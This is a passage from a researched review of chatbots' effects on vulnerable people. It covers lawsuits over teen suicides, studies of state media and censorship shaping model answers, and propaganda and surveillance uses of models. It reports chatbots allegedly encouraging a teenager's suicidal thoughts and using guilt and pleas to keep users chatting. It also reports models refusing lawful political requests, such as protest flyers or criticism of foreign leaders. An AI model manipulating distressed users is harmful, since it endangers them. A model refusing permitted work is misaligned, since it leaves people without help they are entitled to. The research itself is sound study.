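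In May 2025, the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage, an American judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl who had died in Colorado. Because of the settlements, no jury weighed the evidence about cause.

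The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that November that ChatGPT had not caused his death, that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both accounts of the messages could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and, a few messages later, say something that makes the person less likely to call it.

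Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, under a procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that families had sued, saying their teenagers had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said that high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators had contributed to its shortage of cash. With that statement, the company acknowledged that the lawsuits could be expensive but did not concede the families' claims.

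Two days later, a large group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they said the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious risks. This too is an allegation, made in a notice that reserved the states' right to object, and the court did not rule on whether it was true.

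A bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, so any family that hasn't settled may wait longer for a court to examine its claims.

Even a verdict would settle a narrower question than the one researchers ask. A civil jury decides whether a company's conduct more likely than not contributed to one person's death. Jurors can read the conversations in order, which gives them much more detail than any survey, and see whether the distress came first and whether the replies made a bad plan seem sensible. But nobody can observe how the boy's last months would have gone without the chatbot. And because families sue only when something terrible has happened, a hundred cases would still not show how often such harm occurs among more than 20 million monthly users.

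### Whether distressed children seek out chatbots

OpenAI's defence is one version of a more general objection, that unhappy children seek out chatbots and would have been unhappy anyway. This alone could produce a strong link between chatbot use and unhappiness. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 100 are lonely. Half of the lonely teenagers use a companion chatbot, compared with a tenth of the others. That makes 50 of the 140 users lonely (36%), compared with 50 of the 860 non-users (6%). A survey would find loneliness six times as common among users, even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody.

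Cause and effect are also unclear in a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), it found that people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. Confiding in a chatbot might make people feel worse, but people who already feel bad also have more to confide.

Studies that follow the same people over time can help show which came first. *AI Technology Panic* (Huang et al., 2024) twice surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13. Those with more anxiety and depression in the first survey were more dependent on AI in the second, but those who were more dependent at first did not go on to have more anxiety and depression. This supports the objection. However, two surveys can't rule out every other cause, and the study covered AI in general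 at a time when few teenagers had a companion chatbot.

Experiments lasting a week or more have studied adults, and their results differ. De Freitas and colleagues describe earlier work in which people talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and these conversations eased loneliness. In a four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI researchers with 981 adults, those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk more.

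The two explanations can also both be true. A boy might turn to a chatbot because he is lonely, feel better that evening, and see less of his classmates over the following year because he has the chatbot to talk to. Even if distress always came first, chatbots could still harm children, because those who use companions most would be the ones with the fewest people to contradict a bad answer, and perhaps the ones who find it hardest to leave when a character begs them to stay.

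Researchers could test part of this with a company's cooperation. For a random half of its young users, the company could stop its chatbot from using guilt, hints and pleas when they say goodbye, then compare how long the two groups keep chatting, how they sleep and how they feel some months later. This would avoid the main ethical objection to experiments on children, that they put children at additional risk, because it would only remove a feature that many people already suspect is harmful.

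## Audits of how authoritarian governments shape what models say

A government can influence a chatbot's answers directly, by telling the developer what the chatbot may say, as China does. It can also do so indirectly, by controlling the press and the web pages that foreign companies later use to train their models. For example, the Thai government has no authority over American developers, but when a student in Bangkok asks an American chatbot about the monarchy, the answer may be based mostly on text by Thai writers who could go to prison for criticising the king.

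Audit studies can detect both kinds of influence in a model's answers, though not whether readers believe them.

### Following state media into the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) provides the most thorough evidence of indirect influence. Five of its six studies follow Chinese state media from the web into chatbots' answers, and the last looks for a similar pattern in 37 other countries.

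The researchers compared about 189 million Chinese documents from CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, with two sets of state-coordinated media. One set contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that the researchers believe followed scripts from the central government. The other contained about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping, China's leader. A document counted as a match if it shared many five-word sequences with one of these articles. When research assistants checked a sample, they nearly always concluded that matching texts had been copied from each other or from a common source.

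About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the term. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the state's wording from elsewhere.

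Companies seldom publish what they train on, so the second study tested whether five commercial models had memorized phrases from state media. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and gave the models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of them almost exactly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This wording was therefore probably in their training data, but that alone doesn't show that it affected the opinions they express.

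In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 13B, a Meta model originally trained on very little Chinese, on more Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers in Chinese with those of the original model. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o rated the new version's answer as more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

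After the training on 64,000 articles, the researchers asked each version whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, but the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy. Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese.

Because the researchers chose the training text, this experiment is the best evidence that state media can slant what models say. But the effect may be smaller in commercial models. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text to balance the articles, and the articles came last, when training tends to have the most influence.

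### Asking the same question in two languages

If Chinese state media affects commercial models, their answers should favour the government more in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which was originally in Chinese. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance.

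The researchers also used language models as judges, which let them test more models. The larger model from each company showed the bigger gap. The Chinese answer was more favourable 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

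These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable than the other, but not by how much. If a model criticised Xi in both languages but was slightly gentler in Chinese, its Chinese answer would still count as more favourable. The comparison also can't show which answer was more accurate.

The fifth study used real people's questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT users and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Half of the sampled ChatGPT requests about Chinese politics asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or work document, and only 30% sought information or opinions. A slant could therefore reach people who never use a chatbot, such as classmates who hear the essay.

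For the sixth study, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. This matters because no single government can control most of a model's Spanish training text, which comes from the press of some twenty countries, whereas its Vietnamese training text comes mainly from Vietnam. The researchers asked four models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries, in both English and the national language.

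The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favour its government in the national language compared with English. For countries with the freest press, the models were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly more critical in the national one. The pattern largely held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

### Other explanations for the language gap

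Patriotic writing produced without state pressure would not fully explain the results, because it should also have led the models to favour Norway in Norwegian, and they did not. The researchers also tested whether some languages produce more positive answers about everything. When they asked about China and the United States in the 37 languages, the link with press freedom did not appear.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and have less text online, and developers may put less work into training models to answer carefully in their languages. With only 37 countries, the effect of media control is hard to separate from these differences.

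Governments can also shape the text a model learns from without writing any of it. If critics delete their posts or never write them, the model will learn from a web more favourable to the government, even after a developer removes all the propaganda. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, and argue that media control best explains them all together. Their argument is strong for China because the training experiment supports it, but for the other countries it depends much more on a correlation.

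The models in the main studies were old by the time the paper appeared. The researchers collected GPT-3.5's answers for the human raters in November 2023 and finished the 37-country comparison in February 2025. They have since repeated the memory test and both language comparisons on newer models, and the main results held. Every newer model's answers were still more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

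*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer models recite state media more often than older ones. The ten models tested include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the increase may be because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it. Still, the newer results make it unlikely that the language gap was just a flaw in early chatbots.

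### State media from 136 countries

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, taken from FineWeb, a large collection of training text. The paper's definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as outlets whose content a government controls.

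| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State media makes up a large share of the text in some small languages because there is so little other text in them. The collection has only 166,000 pages in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim minority in western China, compared with 636 million in Chinese. One busy news site can therefore supply much of the Uyghur text a model is trained on.

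Controlled outlets supplied about 10% of Uyghur pages, and the other state media pages in Uyghur came from outlets with no label. The database behind the labels also classifies the American government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. One of them, Radio Free Asia, has published news in Uyghur that is highly critical of Beijing. The table doesn't show how much of the text came from each side, so the 10% can't be taken as the share of pages that support the Chinese government.

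The figure for Chinese is much lower than the 1.64% in CulturaX, mainly because Li and colleagues counted pages on state media's own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted the state's wording wherever it appeared.

Controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so the rise does not reflect a large increase in propaganda. Much of the recent change happened because independent broadcasters stopped letting web crawlers copy their sites. Publishers who block crawlers to protect their work may leave models with a larger share of news from governments that allow copying.

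### When a chatbot looks up state media

Many chatbots also search the web while answering, so state media can influence what they say even if the chatbots weren't trained on it. The American think tank FDD (2026), which campaigns on foreign policy, argues that chatbots often send users to state media because it is free, while many large Western news organisations charge readers or block AI companies.

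Li and colleagues asked four models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, and gave them articles from the state media of countries that claimed those territories. The articles moved the models' answers towards the claims of the country that had published them. English articles, which are mostly for foreign readers, had the strongest effect. Someone who asked in Russian which country owns Crimea could therefore get a different answer from someone who asked in Ukrainian.

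When the models received articles from every country that claimed a territory, their answers became more consistent between languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. Wikipedia is a debatable standard for disputed territory. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and these tests gave them only state media, whereas an ordinary search would usually return other sources too.

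An audit of a chatbot with web search tests the search engine as well as the model. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* describes repeating an audit of Persian-language answers about Iran because the first version had not measured two effects separately. The new version includes a test in which each model must use its own search tool.

### What China requires, and what its models leave out

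Direct control is easier to document because China publishes its rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

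Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before opening to the public. Article 21 makes violations punishable under other laws, including those on cybersecurity and data. The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the rules, and its inspectors have checked how models answer politically sensitive questions. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

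Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and early 2025. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. Some answers left out the main point. One described the government's management of the internet without mentioning that it blocks foreign websites. Other answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

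Refusals are clearer evidence of censorship than wrong answers, because models also invent facts about people they know little about. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but so were 6% to 10% of the American models' answers.

Differences in training text explain only part of the gap in refusals. The Chinese models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the rules took effect. This pattern fits censorship by companies trying to comply with the rules, although Pan and Xu note that their study can't prove the rules caused the pattern.

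Direct control also seems to produce a stronger slant than indirect influence does. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of questions, in English as well as Chinese.

A model can censor specific subjects without being authoritarian in general. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, Russia, the European Union and the United States for attitudes such as obedience to authority and support for harsh punishment. Models from authoritarian countries were no more likely than the others to express these attitudes. However, the study tested models only in English, and a model that endorses free speech in the abstract can still refuse to discuss a particular Chinese dissident.

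### Requests to organise people

Research on Chinese social media has found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together for collective action. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether models follow the same pattern. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activities and varied only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused requests in English.

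| Setting of the request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with the same petition in a Chinese one. Only the place had changed, so general caution can't explain the difference.

The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused even requests to organise in support of the government more often (53.7%) than requests that only criticised it (41.7%). These results closely resemble what researchers found on social media, but the models were stricter than the theory predicts, since it says censors allow much of the criticism.

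The models' refusals to help with criticism weren't caused by mistaking it for organising. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four recognised criticism as harmless in this sense about 95% of the time. Companies may find it safer to block too much than to risk a penalty, but Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the refusals came from the rules, the training text or general safety training.

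Counting refusals can also miss censorship. In Chinese, the models avoided the request without openly refusing in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. For instance, they directed the user to official channels. A user who gets such a polite answer may not realise that the model has declined to help.

### American models that apply other countries' laws

The American models in that experiment were also more cautious about China, though no Chinese rule applied to them. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar pattern in more countries. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the board, testing from Australia, examined ten models, nearly all of them American. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with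 restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, compared with 14% for five freer countries.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning often mentioned the laws against insulting the monarch. The refusals may have been a way to protect users who could face arrest, but those laws are little reason to refuse someone in Australia, because a Thai exile there would be no safer without the help.

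Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can avoid these refusals. Nothing in the results suggests that a foreign government asked for them. Some may be side effects of ordinary safety filters. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) ran Wikipedia articles through several moderation systems, and subjects sensitive in China were among those that OpenAI's tool flagged most. Articles about repression often describe violence, which might be enough to trigger a filter.

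### What travels with a downloaded model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A company in Brazil can therefore run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. The model will still censor its answers there if the censorship was trained into the weights, but not if the developer only filters answers on its own website or app.

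Some of the censorship happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's online service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, blocked 55 of 200 requests involving claims critical of China before the model could reply. A company that runs the model on its own servers would avoid these blocks.

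Restrictions trained into a model's weights remain in every copy unless someone trains them out. In the same benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of those critical of China. The researchers distinguish such refusals from Moonshot's blocks, but testing a model through a company's online service can't always show which restrictions would remain in a downloaded copy. Liu and colleagues found that open-weight models also refused more often when a request concerned China (36.8% versus 22.2%). That result covers only two small models, one of them Meta's Llama, so it is weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

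People abroad may not know which model they are using. Geologists have raised concerns about censorship in GeoGPT, a research assistant built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Censorship can also affect subjects that seem unrelated to politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong. A tourist who gets a refusal would probably look elsewhere, but someone who asks who Liu Xiaobo was and gets a fluent answer about a Japanese scientist has much less reason to check.

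## Evidence on people living under authoritarian rule

According to Samokhodskyi, founder of the research group Policy Genome, when Russian speakers ask Alice, an assistant made by the technology company Yandex, who started the war in Ukraine, its answers blame Ukraine and the West. Hardly anyone has measured whether users believe these answers. An authoritarian government can influence which chatbots people use, block rival sources, read what people type and punish them for what they say. The experiments in democracies did not vary any of these conditions.

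### An experiment in China, on genetically modified food

Very few experiments on chatbot persuasion have involved people in authoritarian states. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3. Many Chinese people distrust such food, and some believe the United States uses it as a tool of economic dominance. Participants named their main worry, discussed it with the chatbot for two to six exchanges, and answered the same questions before and after the conversation.

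Participants' average attitude became more favourable, rising from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale (0.58 SD). Their willingness to buy, eat and share the food rose from 3.59 to 4.61. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so there was no control group to show how much their answers would have changed without it. The participants were also far from typical, since 94% had some college education and 87% lived in cities.

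People who reported more experience with AI changed their views less. But among those most worried about the food, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly changed their views more. This is another reason not to treat "AI literacy" as a single trait that protects people from persuasion.

The experiment suggests that Chinese adults respond to a chatbot's arguments roughly as adults elsewhere do, at least on a subject they can discuss safely. It provides little evidence of how they would respond to a chatbot that defends the Communist Party, because an honest opinion about the Party, unlike one about soybeans, can carry a risk of arrest.

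### Why honest answers are hard to collect

Suppose a man's private approval of his leader falls from 60 to 40 out of 100 after he talks to a foreign chatbot. If he reports 90 both times because that is the safe answer, the researchers will conclude that the chatbot had no effect. They could also find persuasion where there was none. If a state chatbot praises the leader, the man may guess which answer the researchers want and raise his rating from 80 to 90 without thinking any better of the leader. Random assignment doesn't remove these errors, because the conversation can change which answers seem safe.

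Researchers can hide individual answers with a list experiment. Half the participants see a few harmless statements, the other half see the same ones plus a sensitive one, and everyone says only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about half of the second group agree with the sensitive statement, but researchers can't tell which participants they are. The method needs a large sample, and it offers little protection in studies of chatbot persuasion, because participants who have just argued with a chatbot about the leader have already put their opinions in writing.

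Surveys of trust in AI have the same problem. For *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 adults in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. They measured emotional trust, such as willingness to share feelings with a chatbot, and trust in its competence, each on a five-point scale. The table compares people whose trust in government institutions was one standard deviation below average with those one standard deviation above.

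| Trust in government institutions | Emotional trust: DeepSeek | Emotional trust: ChatGPT | Trust in competence: DeepSeek | Trust in competence: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 3.81 | 3.62 |

People who trusted the government trusted DeepSeek more than the other chatbot, while those who didn't saw little difference between the two. This could mean that people's trust in the state, or lack of it, carries over to a domestic chatbot. But the survey asked directly whether officials in charge of AI were trustworthy, and cautious respondents might have praised both the officials and the Chinese chatbot. Enough such respondents would produce the same pattern even if their real opinions of the officials and the chatbot were unrelated.

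The sample also consisted largely of young students, all of whom had managed to use foreign AI despite the restrictions on it. The study therefore can't show how much villagers who have only used Chinese apps trust the apps' answers.

### When the state favours some chatbots

A government that limits people's choice of chatbots can expose them to its arguments more often than the eight-week field experiment did, with less risk that they will switch to a rival.

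*Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a Russian law on large AI models that took effect on 1 September 2026. The law offers developers state support, and possibly protected markets, if they meet conditions on Russian ownership, keep data in Russia and respect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS lead development. All four depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill, so the government may seldom need to tell them what a chatbot should say. Euronews (2026) reported that an audit by Policy Genome had found Alice, Yandex's chatbot, censoring itself.

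The monopoly is far from complete, though. A draft bill published in March would have let the Russian government ban or restrict tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. Osborn reported for Reuters that the ministry responsible said the rules would help protect citizens from "covert manipulation". Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) says that the June version dropped the power to ban foreign models. Experts had pointed out that a ban would have shut down the many Russian services that run on open foreign models such as DeepSeek.

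In September, users in 27 Russian regions complained that they couldn't reach ChatGPT, and a block may have begun, according to The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026).

Other governments may also want chatbots they can control. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* argues that demand for "sovereign" AI, together with people's growing reliance on chatbots for information, makes state control easier. It mentions local versions of Chinese models in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that censored human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights.

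A chatbot could reach more people without persuading more of them. Nobody has measured how people respond when they can't switch from a slanted chatbot to another one. They might come to accept what they hear from it every day, or they might use it only for everyday tasks, such as finding recipes, and never discuss politics with it.

### What students did with uncensored internet access

Blocking rival sources affects how soon people learn that they have been misled. The best evidence comes from a field experiment in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018). It randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing either to carry on as usual or to get 18 months of free access to tools for reaching blocked websites. For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students with the tools to read Western news, first through newsletters and then through quizzes with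 small cash prizes.

Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the tools. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the published version by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used them to read foreign news. It gives the sample size as about 1,400.

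With encouragement, students went from spending almost no time reading the *New York Times* in Chinese to an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that most students had underestimated how useful the blocked news would be, and that fear was probably not what had kept them from reading it.

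Reading it changed what they believed. Newly exposed students were 42% more likely to know about protests such as Hong Kong's in 2014 and reported 21% less trust in the government. They were also more pessimistic about the economy and 64% more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. Across all the measures, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

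Chen and Yang's study was better protected against dishonest answers than most surveys are. They could see which foreign websites the students with the tools visited and whether students paid for access themselves, and they gave students an incentive to make honest predictions about the economy. They still measured the main political attitudes with questionnaires, which may understate how critical the students had become.

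Little of this knowledge spread. If one student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Someone who believes a false official story therefore can't count on better-informed friends, or even roommates, to correct her.

David Yang concluded in an American Economic Association research summary that "we need to tell people where to look." A chatbot could do this more easily than a newsletter. When a student asks why graduates can't find work, an uncensored chatbot can mention unemployment figures she didn't know the government had stopped publishing. A state chatbot could instead give her a fluent answer that leaves her no reason to look further.

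The experiment took place between 2015 and 2017, when no Chinese law explicitly regulated the tools. The participants were students at universities in elite cities, not a cross-section of the country. Fear may matter more where the rules are stricter. However, Liu and colleagues, who tested how models respond to requests to organise people, cite research showing that even mild obstacles to getting information deter many people, though determined users can still reach it.

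### Crude propaganda and a fluent messenger

Propaganda can benefit a government without convincing people. Haifeng Huang (2018), in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, tested this in April 2016 with 598 people from a Chinese crowdsourcing site. Some read one of three heavy-handed messages from state media, and the rest read none. Everyone answered anonymously on a website based in the United States, which used "collective walk", a familiar code word for protest.

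The table shows the changes compared with people who read nothing. The opinion score is the sum of five answers, each scored from 0 to 1. Willingness to protest is scored from 0 to 1.

| Message | Opinion of China and its government | Willingness to protest |
|---|---|---|
| A poem idolising Xi Jinping, with a photograph | -0.31 | -0.067 |
| An editorial attacking a critic of the government | -0.20 | -0.084 |
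| A claim that 95% of overseas viewers liked a state television gala | -0.05, could be chance | -0.059 |
| All three combined | -0.19 | -0.069 |

The messages made people think worse of the government but also made them less willing to protest against it. The separate effects of the poem and the gala on willingness to protest narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the combined figure is more reliable. Huang's explanation is that a state able to force absurd messages on everyone must be powerful, and that people know others have seen the messages too.

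Measuring only attitudes would have made this propaganda look like a failure. Similarly, a Russian who laughs at Alice's account of the war may still conclude that opposing the government is hopeless, since even her phone's assistant repeats the official line. But a chat is private, so she can't be sure her neighbours get the same answers. A chatbot may therefore be worse than a nightly news programme at displaying the government's power.

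A chatbot is probably better at the subtler kind of propaganda, which looks like credible information. In Neo's survey experiment with 2,236 people, misinformation that put a positive spin on the economy or air pollution improved people's view of these issues and increased support for the Chinese government. A chatbot could also answer each person's objections. If a father doubts that the air is cleaner because his son still coughs, it could suggest another cause for the cough as well as explain the statistics.

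*Twisted Tongue* argues that subtle propaganda may become less persuasive when a policy changes and the new arguments contradict the old ones. It is based on a survey in December 2022, while China was abandoning its strict COVID policy. Readers may still be able to find a newspaper's old articles and see the contradiction. A company can update a chatbot overnight, however, and a user who remembers the old answer may find that the new version denies it, though she may have saved the conversation.

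None of these experiments tested conversation, and their results differ too much to predict the size of a chatbot's effect. They do suggest measuring what people are willing to do separately from what they believe. Li and colleagues cite research linking state media with less protest, which could happen because people's beliefs change or because they become less willing to protest.

### When the police may be reading

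Unlike newspaper readers, people who talk to a chatbot tell it what they think of what it says. A state that can read these conversations could learn who is angry, about what, and which reply calmed them down.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, the Russian bill introduced in June required data for the models it called sovereign and national to be stored in Russia. Keeping conversations there would make them easier for the Russian authorities to obtain, though this doesn't show that anyone is reading them.

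It isn't clear whether surveillance makes people easier or harder to persuade. Someone who suspects that the police are reading her conversation might treat the chatbot as an official and discount what it says. She might also stop objecting. In the adult experiments, people could argue back, and the model's replies to their objections may have helped persuade them. Without objections to answer, a state chatbot might be less persuasive, but a user who never puts the case against its claims into her own words might also be easier to persuade.

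Surveillance may do more than persuasion to keep people from correcting false beliefs. A woman in Minsk who has heard that an election was rigged can't safely ask a state chatbot whether it is true, and she may be just as reluctant to ask a colleague. She could half-believe the official result for years even if no conversation ever persuaded her of it.

Where dissent is punished, people can be harmed by being persuaded of something true as well as something false. If a foreign chatbot correctly convinces a woman that an election was rigged and she repeats it at work, she could lose her job. If a state chatbot convinces her son that a war will be short and easy, he may volunteer for it. An experiment that recorded only how far their opinions moved on a hundred-point scale would miss most of the harm.

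People under authoritarian rule may be especially vulnerable to claims about what others think. Liu and colleagues summarise a long line of research on why protest depends on such beliefs. Protesting is dangerous when few people join and safer when many do, and repression makes everyone hide their views. If a chatbot told a thousand dissatisfied people that nearly all their neighbours support the government, none of them could easily check, and each might decide to stay at home without changing her opinion of the government. No published experiment seems to have tested this with a chatbot, though using one this way would be cheap for a government.

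### Operations that use language models

State-linked operators also use models to write propaganda for people who have never used a state chatbot. Most of the research on its effects concerns foreign audiences. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared real articles by foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and found that GPT-3's text was highly persuasive to American readers. The researchers generated the GPT-3 articles for an experiment, so the result shows what the technology could do rather than what any government had achieved with it.

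*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a website with ties to Russia that began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more articles, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. These results don't show how many people read the site, or whether anyone who chose to read it changed their mind.

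Another tactic is to publish material for chatbots to find and repeat. Riddle, a publication about Russia, says that Russian propagandists are already trying to influence what language models tell people. This could reach readers who would never visit a Russian website, but the number of planted articles again measures the propagandists' effort rather than their effect on readers.

Authoritarian governments can persuade foreign audiences even without AI. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025) reports an experiment that showed people in 19 countries real messages from the Chinese and American governments. The Chinese messages persuaded people that China's political model was superior. Many Chinese citizens can't easily compare such messages with critical reporting, as people abroad usually can, so the messages may not work equally well in China.

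OpenAI has reported misuse of its models in operations aimed at exiles and minorities. In May 2024, it said that a Chinese network known as Spamouflage had used its models for, among other things, posts disparaging critics of the Chinese government. It found no sign that the models had meaningfully increased the audience of this or any other operation in the report.

Later reports describe surveillance more than persuasion. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests against China in Western countries. That October, it described a user who had asked for help planning a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people deemed "high-risk". OpenAI could see the user drafting a plan but could not see whether anyone built the system.

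Such a system could matter more to an exile with relatives in Xinjiang than a thousand unconvincing posts, because it could frighten her into silence without changing her mind. These reports also cover only what one company could detect on its own products. The company can't detect a government's use of an open-weight model on the government's own computers, so the domestic operations with the greatest advantages are also the least likely to appear in the reports.

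### Chatbots as a way round censorship

The same technology can carry information that a government wants to keep out. A foreign model can explain a banned book in the reader's own language and answer questions about it without linking to a blocked website. In the Chinese food experiment, a chatbot made people more favourable to a technology that many Chinese people distrust. The researchers judged that credible sources supported 88% of its factual claims. But a government might welcome that change of view, since it did not threaten anyone in power.

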